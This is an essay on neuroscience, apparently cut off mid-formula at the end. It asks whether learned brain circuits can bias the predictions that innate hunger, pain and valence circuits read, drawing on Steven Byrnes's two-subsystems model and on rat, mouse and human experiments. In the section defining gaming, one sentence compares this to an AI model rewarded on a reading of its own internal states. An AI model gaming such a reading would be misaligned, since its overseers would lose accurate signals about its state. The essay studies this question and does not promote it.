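# Can the learned parts of a brain game the innate circuits that read their predictions?

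## What do innate brain circuits read from the learned parts of the brain?

Much of what people want depends on ideas that no gene could specify, such as a promotion, a good grade or the cake in a particular shop window. Whether such an idea attracts or repels them seems to depend at least partly on old, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which deal with hunger, thirst, pain, fear and the like. How these circuits connect to learned ideas is an open question in neuroscience. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed that the innate circuits read predictions that learned circuits make about a thought, since they cannot read the thought directly, and give out reward based on those predictions.

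If the proposal is right, a hungry person should find it rewarding to imagine eating cake. A learned circuit would treat the thought as a sign of sugar to come, and an innate circuit would respond to this prediction by marking the thought as good. Imagining a cake is also easier than baking one, so why don't hungry people do it all day? Either something keeps the prediction accurate, or an imagined cake does not produce the same prediction as a real one. The same puzzle arises wherever a brain learns to predict what its own innate circuits reward, because the learner might come to bias those predictions in its own favour.

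### The interface problem

Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve only through learning. The parts that learn from scratch form the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It holds specific rules for the needs of a species, such as which muscles to contract to vomit or when to raise goosebumps. It also sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's view, this is how broadly similar learning machinery produces nut-burying in squirrels and a concern with social standing in humans.

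Some innate rules need nothing from the learned parts. Mice have a brainstem circuit that responds to an expanding dark blob in the upper field of view, which is usually a bird, and it connects directly to a circuit for running away. Evolution could connect the two circuits because each is in the same place in every mouse. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent birds too, but which neurons represent them depends on that mouse's history, so the genome can't specify a connection to them in advance. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a mostly innate structure in the brainstem.

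A second visual system does not help with abstract ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work describes a researcher who blunders in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents "scientist", and evolution could not have built in the concept, yet some innate circuit apparently reacts to it. The essay connects this to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols get attached to the things they stand for.

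### From a thought to a reward

Byrnes's solution is a loop that begins in the thought generator, roughly the cortex, which settles on a thought. The thought can be a perception, a memory, a plan or a mixture of these. The cortex learns its model of the world through self-supervised learning: it predicts incoming sense data and corrects itself when a prediction fails, with no reward involved. A child who expects a ball to bounce, and sees it land dead, stops expecting that ball to bounce. Reinforcement learning, which makes whatever preceded reward more likely to recur and whatever preceded pain less likely, guides the choice among the thoughts that the model allows. Because the model limits these thoughts, someone sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but cannot sincerely think that it is happening.

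The thought then goes to the thought assessors, of which Byrnes supposes there are hundreds or thousands. Each is a learned predictor that can draw on anything in the thought generator to forecast one signal of the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps. An assessor for crying may have learned to respond to the neurons that represent kittens shivering in the rain, because activity in those neurons has preceded tears before. Those neurons are part of a model of the world, but they can now also trigger tears, even when the kittens are only imagined. Together the forecasts form a kind of scorecard, with the same entries for every thought. This lets the genome hold a rule about what to do when the entry for sweet taste is high, even though it cannot hold a rule about cheesecake or job applications.

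The steering subsystem applies its innate rules to this scorecard and to its own sensory information about pain, taste and the state of the body. One result is valence, a moment-to-moment assessment of whether the current thought is good or bad. In his *Valence series* (2023), Byrnes compares it to the mechanism that makes a bacterium swim straight while conditions improve and tumble in a random direction when they worsen. A thought with positive valence continues, and any action it contains goes ahead. Negative valence discards the thought, and the thought generator produces another. Valence in this sense is closer to motivation than to pleasure. For example, a person climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater has a positive-valence thought in mind but may not enjoy the climb.

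Finally, the steering subsystem sends each assessor a ground-truth signal, which is the value the assessor should have predicted, and the assessor's connections change to bring its predictions closer to that value. If a shock arrives and the assessor for freezing in fear was not active beforehand, similar thoughts will activate it more easily next time. The innate circuit doesn't need to understand anything to do this, because it only has to detect a shock that has already happened.

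In machine learning terms, this is an actor-critic system. The actor proposes what to do, and the critic, trained on past rewards, estimates how good the proposal is. Byrnes's thought generator, which includes a world-model, is the actor, and the assessor that forecasts valence is the critic. He admits that the fit is loose. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward depends on the state of the world and the action taken, but in his picture of the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking, which is largely why the question about cake arises.

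The thought generator also receives a copy of the valence signal and learns to predict it, as it does sights and sounds. People can therefore imagine a feeling without having it at full strength. Someone who imagines being furious may have a slightly raised pulse, but not one as high as a furious person's. Byrnes accepts that an imagined valence can push the real valence in the same direction, because it is part of the thought. But he maintains that they are different signals, and that only the real one determines whether a thought is kept or discarded.

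### Accepting the guess and overriding it

The valence assessor supplies a guess, which the steering subsystem can accept or override. In accept mode (Byrnes's term is "defer-to-predictor"), it issues the guess as the actual valence. The learning subsystem then entirely determines whether the thought survives, even though the signal passes through an innate circuit. In override mode, the innate circuit issues a different value, calculated from the other assessors or its own sensory inputs. Byrnes doubts that the two modes are cleanly separated and thinks something like a weighted average is more likely. The mode can also differ between signals, so the brain can accept the guess about valence while overriding the guess about goosebumps.

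Accept mode lets an animal act to get things that are not yet in reach. Byrnes argues in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (revised 2024) that a circuit predicting only a fraction of a second ahead can forecast something like a meal in the next ten minutes if a closed loop feeds its output back to it. He relates this to temporal-difference learning, which trains each estimate partly on the next one. A biased guess would also be hardest to correct in accept mode, because the signal that should correct it is then a copy of the guess.

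The best-known evidence for override mode comes from rats and very salty water. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained twelve rats with three levers. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube delivered salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the far wall.

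One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of sodium deficiency, which the rats had supposedly never experienced. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no fluid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They showed no extra interest in the control lever, and their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change. The rats did not taste the strong salt solution again until later that day, and most of their reactions to it were now signs of liking. Several days later, after their sodium had been restored, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

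Past rewards alone cannot explain this, because the lever had only ever led to something disgusting. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, interprets the result as an override. The valence assessor still forecast something bad, but another assessor forecast salt, and an innate rule that salt is good for a salt-deprived body took precedence. On this interpretation, the learning subsystem supplied the forecast of salt, and the steering subsystem supplied the knowledge of how valuable salt was.

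Robinson and Berridge have an explanation of their own, which places the change in mesocorticolimbic circuits. These run from the midbrain's dopamine cells to the nucleus accumbens and prefrontal cortex, regions that fall largely on the learned side of Byrnes's division. They write the pull of a cue as

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ + log κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the cue at the moment the rat meets it, rₜ its learned value, r̃ the reward as adjusted for the rat's present state, κ a factor for that state, and γ a discount on what comes later. In the state in which the rat was trained κ equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and the learned value stands. A large κ can lift a negative value above zero. The addition matters here: a factor that multiplied a negative value would only make a bad cue worse. In a separate group of rats they also measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, and found that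 the lever and the salt appetite together raised it in part of the nucleus accumbens by 1,700% over baseline. That locates the activity. It does not locate the rule that salt is now good, which could act on the accumbens from elsewhere, so the measurement leaves both explanations standing.

Byrnes is not sure that the case involves an override. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt before, and their ordinary feed probably tasted slightly salty, so the valence assessor may have generalised from these mild experiences to a strong one. He thinks this explanation is less likely but worth testing.

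A contrasting experiment suggests that little of what the brain has learned may reach the innate circuits. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they later tested the rats thirsty rather than hungry, the rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar-water while thirsty. Byrnes's explanation is that the learning subsystem could predict sugar-water, and the steering subsystem had a rule in favour of drinking when thirsty, but the learning subsystem sent it no forecast of drinking. Delay may be the reason. In the salt experiment, the solution arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, eight seconds after the lever had appeared, whereas these rats had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

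Byrnes concludes that forecasts of bodily events fade steeply with time and distraction, while forecasts of valence reach much further ahead. An early study by Balleine fits this conclusion. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when full, but they did not then open the flap in front of the food. The smell of food behind the flap might explain the difference, though a later experiment that varied the delay more deliberately pointed the same way. Byrnes added in 2026 that some bodily forecasts in humans probably reach further than he had first thought. If his conclusion is right, the idea of having cake next week barely changes the forecast of sweet taste. The idea appeals almost entirely because of the valence forecast, which the steering subsystem often accepts.

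### What counts as gaming

Gaming here means any learned change that improves what an innate circuit or a reward function reads without bringing about the condition that the reading is meant to track. A reward function is the formula that scores an artificial learner, and the parallel case is an AI model rewarded on a reading of its own internal states. For a forecast of sweet taste, the condition is sugar on the tongue. For valence, the condition is harder to state. Byrnes describes the guess about valence as roughly an estimate of how life is going, given everything the animal knows and plans, and no single later event shows whether such an estimate is right. It will therefore be harder to establish that a brain has gamed its valence than that it has gamed a forecast of sweet taste.

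Gaming differs from ordinary error. When the salt lever came out on the day of the test, no salt followed, so the rats' innate circuits were responding to a false prediction. This was an ordinary error, because the rats had learned the prediction when the lever really did signal salt, and it failed because the experimenters had cut the connection. It would have been gaming if the rats had learned to think of the lever in their home cages because each thought brought positive valence, and had kept doing so while their bodies stayed short of sodium. Thin or outdated evidence can make predictions wrong in either direction, whereas gaming pushes them towards whatever improves the reading, and persists because of that improvement.

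Gaming also differs from deliberate self-deception, in which a person half knows the truth and sets out to avoid it. A small shift of attention that happens to raise valence can recur through reinforcement alone, without anyone intending it. Byrnes warns against treating the two subsystems as rival agents. He considers the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own steering subsystem", which might score well on every entry and so be approved by the circuits it threatens. He thinks it would be a misunderstanding to see this as one subsystem outwitting the other, because he pictures them as two gears in one machine. The definition of gaming doesn't require a second agent either, only a reading, a condition, and a learning process that can improve the reading without improving the condition.

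### How far neuroscientists accept the account

This account is one researcher's synthesis, not a consensus. Byrnes presents it as what he currently believes and has made little effort to tie it to other hypotheses in the literature. It appears as a series of posts and as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which is mainly about how people could safely use an AI built on the brain's principles. Byrnes points out that the broad division into a learned and an innate part is not original to him. Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build theories of the cortex, give similar accounts. The *Asterisk* essay, which adopts his picture, describes a good deal of overlap with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposals and with the writing of Max Bennett and Beren Millidge.

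That essay also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. The finding gives some support to the division into subsystems, but much less to thought assessors. The essay concedes that Byrnes's ideas about where the assessors are in the brain are not fully worked out, and that his theory is "far from validated in its details".

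One complaint is that the scheme revives the "triune brain", a discredited theory that evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes grants the resemblance but rejects the evolutionary story. He says the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems half a billion years ago.

A deeper objection comes from brain development. Critics versed in neuroscience have told Byrnes that the cortex never starts from scratch, because its wiring and refinement happen together. Neurons in the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids have been shut since birth already respond to lines at particular angles. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina, and blocking them badly disrupts the cortex. Byrnes replies that learning from scratch doesn't mean a blank slate. Evolution may fix the architecture and the learning rules, and a cortex that learns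 from the retina's own waves is still learning. One reader of his post on *The "short-term predictor"* accepted that a hardwired circuit has nothing stable to attach to if everything upstream of it is learned, but saw no clear argument that everything upstream is learned.

The dispute matters for gaming because where evolution fixes in advance what particular cortical neurons represent, an innate circuit could read them without a learned predictor in between. That would leave one fewer prediction that could be biased.

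## How could the learned parts bias what is read?

A thought assessor learns from its ground-truth signal, not from reward. Byrnes (2021) argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* that brains keep the two signals apart because a predictor trained on reward would drift towards whatever predictions brought more of it. So the cortex cannot simply train an assessor to give favourable forecasts. But the assessor's output also depends on its input, which the thought generator supplies. A person can think of something else, gather different evidence, drop a line of thought before reaching its bad ending, or come to see the same situation in terms the assessor does not respond to.

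### Choosing the thought

People have some influence over reactions they cannot produce directly, because they can choose what to imagine. For example, they cannot activate their tear glands the way they lift an arm, but Byrnes describes how they can call up tears on command by picturing kittens. This works because a crying assessor can respond to kittens that are only imagined.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain would let imagined things set off real reactions. The genome can build a circuit that detects a large spider in the field of view, but not one that detects a large spider behind the sofa, because the only sign of that spider is what the person believes. If the innate circuit punished only the sight, the person would feel better on closing their eyes, and would soon learn that an unseen spider brings no punishment. A learned predictor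 upstream of the reward can generalise from the seen spider to the suspected one, since the two thoughts have much in common, so the punishment continues with the eyes shut. The drawback is that an innate circuit which responds to a spider someone believes in can also respond, to some degree, to one they only imagine.

Crying at will is not gaming in itself, because a person can do it without having learned anything from the result. A hungry person's daydreams of cake would be gaming if they became more frequent because they raised valence. The world-model limits such gaming because imagining something and sincerely thinking that it is happening are different thoughts, and an assessor can learn to respond to only one of them.

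### Choosing the evidence

A bias would go deeper if it changed what a person expected. To show why brains mostly avoid this, Byrnes imagines Ned, whose brain has an unusual learning rule. Whenever something bad happens, every connection changes to make that event less likely in future. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule usefully makes his next camping trip less appealing. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

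Real visual systems avoid that last change because they learn by predicting sense data, whether or not the data are welcome. Someone who hopes for a full wallet and finds it empty ends up believing it is empty. As Byrnes notes in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), people do not spend all day opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash.

Even when reward is kept away from perception, it still trains actions, including whether Ned opens his eyes. It also trains voluntary attention, which people direct at something because they want to. Byrnes calls this a loophole. The world-model learns from whatever data it gets, and reward shapes the behaviour that selects the data. His example is someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They cannot adopt the belief at will, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty results, and avoid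 thinking too hard about what they are doing. Self-supervised learning on those stories then produces a strong and sincere belief.

This can work even when every assessor correctly forecasts what would follow if socialists were as violent as the reader now thinks. The error is in the world-model, which learned in the normal way from a lopsided sample.

Few people deceive themselves so methodically. More often, on Byrnes's account, a person already believes something and finds the idea of doubting it unpleasant. If they doubted it, they might lose their friends' respect or have to do a lot of work to rebuild their understanding of the subject. They have learned from experience that taking a good counterargument seriously sometimes leads to doubt. Because people plan ahead, even the first step, such as opening a book that contains the counterargument, feels unpleasant. So they never open it,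 though they may wish they wanted to.

Experiments would need to measure how strongly this biases beliefs, but the mechanism doesn't require any reward on beliefs. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander suggests a more direct effect, in which reinforcement learning spills over from planning into perception and a bad encounter with a lion affects the circuits that recognise lions. That would be a mild version of Ned's condition.

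### Stopping early

Valence also affects how long a person pursues a question. Byrnes illustrates this with someone who wants to open a coconut and does not know how. They hold the end of a plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", and search for a beginning that would plausibly lead there. The search may take many thoughts, and most of them will fail. Byrnes assumes that valence is roughly additive, so that a thought made up of a step x and an ending e has the valence

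V(x, e) ≈ V(x) + V(e)

The person wants the open coconut, so V(e) is positive and raises the value of every thought that contains it, including thoughts that don't lead to a solution. This keeps the search going.

Suppose the same person has designed a widget and asks how it might fail. They have to imagine the widget failing, which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. V(e) is now negative, and this can make them reject a step that would be harmless or even interesting by itself. The person avoids starting the search, or drops it at the slightest excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why people rarely look for flaws in their own plans without training. It would also explain why organisations often give the job to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail because their role is to find failures.

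Sometimes the outcome a person wants is failure. When an adult tells a small child to do something without help, the child may make a dramatic show of being unable to do it, because failure would prove the request unreasonable. Byrnes's account predicts that the child will then search eagerly for reasons why the task is impossible. He also allows an exception for involuntary attention. A bad itch holds a person's attention even if they don't want to think about it, so when the brain discards one unpleasant thought about the itch, the next thought is also about the itch. He explains anxious rumination in the same way.

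Breaking off a train of thought has a further effect, which is that the thinker never learns where it would have led. Dayan and Huys (2008), in *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, explored the consequences in a simulation. They treated a thought as an action that moves the thinker from one state to another. Their model had 800 internal states, half of which led mostly towards good endings and half mostly towards bad ones, and 200 endings, again half good and half bad. An internal state had no value of its own. Its value V was an average of the endings to which it led, with distant endings counting for less. From a state s, the train of thought continued with probability

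p = min(1, e^(αV(s)))

where α is the strength of an inhibiting signal that Dayan and Huys attribute to serotonin. A state with a positive value never interrupts the train. With α at 20, a state worth only −0.1 lets the train continue about 14% of the time. After an interruption, a new train started from a random internal state.

With no inhibition, the simulation learned the values of good and bad states about equally well over 20,000 trains of thought. With inhibition at α = 20, its estimates for the bad states stayed too high, because all estimates started at zero and it seldom reached the worst endings that would have lowered them. It spent 55% of its time among the good internal states, compared with 50% once Dayan and Huys switched the inhibition off. The average outcome of its thoughts was also better with inhibition, although the available good and bad endings were the same throughout.

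This comes close to gaming, because the average improves even though what the thoughts are about does not. However, Dayan and Huys regard the inhibition as an innate response to a learned prediction, and only the optimistic values that result from it are learned. Those values also depend on the inhibition. When Dayan and Huys removed it after learning, trains of thought continued to endings much worse than the values had predicted, and the average outcome became slightly negative.

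The optimism also depends on the initial estimates. If a state's initial value were far below its true value, the model would stop there too, and the estimate would have little chance of being corrected. Stopping early therefore tends to preserve whatever a person assumed about an unpleasant subject, and it produces optimism only when that assumption was milder than the truth.

### An experiment on pruning

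Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, looked for this kind of stopping in people. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed sum of money. The largest gain was 140 pence. On each trial, a volunteer started from a random box and had to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, between two and eight. Eight moves allow 256 sequences.

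The volunteers had first practised the layout until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. On half the trials they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing results in between, which forced them to plan.

Some moves caused a large loss, and sometimes the largest gain came right after it. The loss was 70 pence for fifteen people, 100 pence for sixteen and 140 pence for fifteen. When it was 140 pence, people could always avoid it by taking an equally good route, so refusing to think past the loss didn't reduce their earnings. Refusing could cost them money when the loss was 100 pence, and it cost the most when the loss was 70 pence.

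A person might avoid the large loss because they stopped thinking when they came to it, or because they thought the whole route through and still disliked it. To separate these, Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models to the choices. The central one gives a move a from box s the value

Q(a, s) = R(a, s) + (1 − γ) max Q(a′, s′)

where R is the immediate gain or loss, s′ the box to which the move leads, a′ a possible next move, and γ the probability that the person stops thinking at that point. The model allows one value of γ after a large loss and another everywhere else. If the value after a large loss were one half, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 would seem to be worth −70 + 70 = 0, when in fact it earns 70 pence. A different route that earned 20 would look better.

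A model in which people considered every sequence to its end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which included the two stopping probabilities and a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well on earlier trials, predicted 91%. People were usually more likely to stop after a large loss than at other points, which Huys and colleagues call pruning. This was true in 14 of 15 cases when the loss was 70 pence, 12 of 16 when it was 100, and 14 of 15 when it was 140. Pruning was no weaker in the groups for which it was expensive.

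The volunteers weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but this did not account for the pruning, because the models still needed the extra stopping. People were able to face the loss, since they would often go through it in a three-move sequence to reach the gain behind it. But they tended to miss the same route when it lay deep inside a five-move sequence. Pruning seems to matter most when there is too much to think through.

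Later studies found the same pattern but did not support every finding of the original 2012 study. In that study, volunteers with more symptoms of mild depression pruned more after losses. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, gave the task to 30 depressed people who were not taking medication and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned, but the amount did not differ between them and was not related to symptoms. Their study used only the loss of 140, at which pruning had carried no penalty in 2012. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (2024) used a loss of 70, and a model with pruning again fitted best. Pruning was stronger in people with the disorder.

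People also stop thinking ahead for reasons unrelated to unpleasantness. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025) describes a game in which players steered a spaceship between planets and tended to ignore improbable outcomes, apparently to save effort. Huys and colleagues had allowed for this kind of effort-saving by estimating a general stopping rate, and they found additional pruning after losses. That result resembles Byrnes's rule that negative valence discards a thought. But they inferred the thoughts from key presses, and their task cannot show which brain circuits cut them short.

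### Re-describing

A person can also keep thinking about an unpleasant situation but come to represent it differently. Byrnes's main example is sympathy. In *Social drives 1* he proposes an innate circuit that makes it pleasant when a friend or admired person seems happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. The circuit needs a signal that the current thought concerns a person, and Byrnes supposes that a learned predictor provides it.

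The displeasure of seeing a friend suffer can lead someone to help, or to do anything else that relieves the displeasure. Byrnes lists five other ways to relieve it. The simplest is to look away and think about something else. A person can also keep looking without any gut sense that someone is there, perhaps by dwelling on a deformity instead of a face, or by seeing an automaton instead of a human being with feelings. They can see the sufferer as an enemy, whose pain then feels good, or as unimportant, which weakens sympathy but does not abolish it. Or they can come to feel that the sufferer is really doing fine.

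Each of these brings relief, so reward can strengthen it, even though the sufferer is no better off. If this happens as Byrnes describes, it fully meets the definition of gaming. The predictor may still work as before. It learned to respond to certain representations of people, and the current thought no longer contains one.

A description could also shift without anyone looking for relief. Byrnes argues that the brain groups similar things into categories, and that valence is one of the features it compares. In his example, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is apt to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. If the idea of a fellow human being usually carries positive valence, an observer might for the same reason not see someone they find repellent as a fellow human being.

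Psychologists use "dehumanisation" to mean failing to see someone as fully human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) explains that others use the word for treating people in ways that harm their humanity. Only the psychological sense concerns what an assessor might read. Social Science Space's *Seeing Others as Fully Human* (2015) describes some evidence for this failure from brain scans. In imaging studies discussed by the psychologist Lasana Harris, areas involved in social cognition failed to respond to pictures of homeless people or drug addicts.

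Such scans fit a missing signal, but they do not show that it is missing because people wanted to avoid discomfort. There may never have been much sympathy to avoid. The essay *Dehumanization is not a thing* argues that people ignore the tragedies of others by default, and only sometimes justify this afterwards by describing the victims as less than human. On that view, the description cannot explain the indifference because it comes later.

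In experiments, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that dehumanising victims increases violence that serves some unrelated goal, but not violence that responds to a moral offence, according to Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims' Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All*. This can fit Byrnes's list, because someone who sees the victim as an enemy doesn't need to stop seeing them as a person in order to harm them.

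The enemy label may not be so powerful either. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed to a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, while 31% said they would not. People may act differently in war than they say they would, but these answers are hard to reconcile with a label that simply reverses sympathy. The reader asked whether vivid signs of pain can temporarily override the label.

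### Beliefs, feelings and what people look at

Choosing the thought changes a momentary feeling, but someone who cries over imagined kittens does not come to believe they are real. Choosing the evidence changes a belief, which can last for years and which the assessors read whenever it comes to mind. Stopping early at first changes only what a person looks at, and it affects beliefs by leaving estimates unrevised.

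Re-describing can do more than one of these things. A passer-by who decides that a beggar is secretly well off has changed a belief. Another passer-by may have lost any gut sense that the beggar is a person but would still say he is one if asked, so only the feeling has changed. These differences affect how easily experience can correct the bias. Someone with a false belief about what is in their wallet can discover the mistake by looking inside, but someone who always turns away from a subject never sees the evidence that would correct them.

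## What corrects a biased prediction, and when does correction fail?

If someone wrongly believes their wallet is full, looking inside corrects the belief, whatever they hoped to find. A thought assessor has to be corrected differently, because its error shows only when the signal it predicts, such as a sweet taste, arrives or fails to arrive.

Someone who daydreams about cake may know there is none in the house, but their assessor may still predict too much sugar.

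Habits of attention can go wrong too, and reward has to correct them. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes observes that most people do not fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. If they are wrong they get wet, so they have plenty of chances to learn to check through reinforcement. A mistaken view about politics rarely harms its holder directly, and Byrnes thinks this is why motivated reasoning is much more common in politics. Correction seems to work best when the feedback comes soon and the learner cannot produce it for itself.

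### Hunger neurons in mice

AgRP neurons in the mouse hypothalamus provide a good biological example. They are named after a protein they release and sit in the arcuate nucleus, a small region at the base of the hypothalamus. Fasting activates them. A well-fed mouse eats voraciously when experimenters switch them on, and a mouse stops eating when experimenters silence or destroy them. For years most researchers thought these neurons tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood. If they did only that, their activity should fall gradually as a meal takes effect.

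Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, found a much faster response. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and recorded the light through an optical fibre while the mice moved about. In mice that had fasted overnight, the signal began to drop as soon as a pellet of chow appeared, and after five minutes it was down by 37%. The time constant, the time taken to complete roughly 63% of the change, was about 20 seconds. Video recordings showed that 96% of the drop happened before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size produced no drop, and chow had little effect in mice that had eaten as much as they liked.

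No nutrients had reached the blood yet, so the drop must depend on some prediction. Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons shift in advance to the activity they would have after the meal, perhaps so that the mouse stops searching and starts eating. In Byrnes's terms, this looks like an innate circuit accepting a guess. The guess also reflects the quality of the food. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice, and by 24% even in well-fed ones. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* summarizes the general finding that the drop anticipates how many calories the mouse will eat.

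Chen and colleagues then made the prediction fail. When they hid peanut butter under the cage, where the mice could smell it but not see or reach it, the signal fell by only 12% and returned to its starting level within eight minutes. In another test, they put chow in the cage and removed it after two minutes. The signal recovered with a time constant of 258 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the drop. The rebound was smaller in mice that kept the food for half an hour, as expected if they had eaten some of it. The hunger signal therefore returns when no meal follows, but food that a mouse never eats can reduce it for several minutes.

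Whether those minutes benefit the mouse depends on how the activity feels. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, switched the hunger neurons on artificially and found that mice avoided the activation. If the activity is unpleasant, a mouse could in principle get some relief by seeking out the smell of food it cannot reach. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice instead learn to eat after finding food, because the hunger returns if they don't.

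A mouse keeps eating after its hunger neurons fall quiet, which would be odd if it ate only to quiet them. A later paper, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), argues that the neurons' activity has a lasting positive, reinforcing effect. If so, fooling the neurons into silence would benefit the mouse less, because the drive to eat would outlast their activity.

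### What keeps the neurons quiet

Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017), in *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity*, separated two influences on AgRP neurons. The sight and smell of food cause a rapid but brief drop in the neurons' activity. Calories cause a slower, lasting drop proportional to the number of calories. Mice needed only one experience with a food for its appearance to lower the activity in advance.

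Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System* describes how researchers tricked hunger neurons in mice by giving the animals a gel that contained calories and later a gel that contained none. The calorie-free gel silenced the neurons for only about 200 seconds. This is close to a direct measurement of how long a false prediction can suppress an innate hunger signal before the lack of nutrients brings it back.

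The brief drop and the lasting one seem to have different causes. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2025) recorded neurons in a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus that excite the hunger neurons. These input neurons fall silent within seconds of food appearing, with a time constant of 7.5 seconds, and then gradually recover. But the hunger neurons stay quiet for at least tens of minutes after the mouse has eaten, so something else must be keeping their activity low by then. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (2023), this includes feedback from the gut. The feedback does not depend on any one hormone. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* (2025), blocking the receptor for one gut hormone, GIP, only partly weakened the response to nutrients,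 and the response did not require the receptor for another, GLP-1.

These recordings measure light from many neurons at once, which could hide differences between them. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues (2015) instead recorded the electrical spikes of individual neurons. Hungry mice licked a spout for liquid food, and the researchers varied the delay before the food became available to separate responses to the spout from responses to feeding. One example AgRP neuron fired far less during the 45 minutes after feeding began than before the spout appeared.

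It is less clear how much of the first, rapid drop comes from learning. Chocolate was new to the mice that Chen and colleagues tested, but the mice's hunger neurons responded to it on the first trial. By the fourth trial, the time constant of the response had shortened from 40 seconds to 17. So part of the response seems to need no experience of the particular food, and part seems to be learned.

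The experiments also used real food, or at least its smell, so they do not show that a mouse can quieten its hunger neurons by imagining a meal. The return of hunger corrects the innate circuit's reading but may not change the prediction behind it. A mouse whose hunger returns after it eats a calorie-free gel today might respond to the gel in the same way tomorrow. The prediction improves only if its failure changes the learned connections that produced it.

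### A toy model of learning from disappointment

A small calculation can illustrate what this learning step involves. The numbers are invented, and the model is far simpler than any brain. Let p be an assessor's forecast, between 0 and 1, that a thought about cake will lead to sugar. After each such thought the forecast changes by the rule

p ← p + α(outcome − p)

where the outcome is 1 if sugar arrives and 0 if it does not. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the assessor removes each time.

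Suppose p starts at 1, α is 0.2, and the person only fantasises, so no sugar ever arrives. The first fantasy lowers p to 0.8. After five fantasies p is 0.33, and after ten it is 0.11.

Now suppose that sugar follows 30% of the thoughts, because some are plans that the person carries out, and that the assessor gets the same input for plans and fantasies. Then p settles near 0.3 and typically fluctuates by about 0.15. A forecast of 0.3 is correct on average but too high for every fantasy and too low for every plan that works. Further learning will not remove this error unless the assessor gets an input that differs between plans and fantasies. With such an input, it would learn a forecast near 0 for fantasies and near 1 for plans.

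Correction can also fail because no learning takes place. If α is 0, p stays at 1 however many fantasies come to nothing.

The result is the same, for a different reason, if the innate circuit accepts the guess and sends it back as the target. The outcome in the formula is then p itself, so the error is p − p = 0, and the assessor learns nothing even if it can learn very quickly.

Between these extremes, the target might be a blend. If the guess makes up a share w of the target and the real outcome makes up the rest, the error becomes

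(1 − w)(outcome − p)

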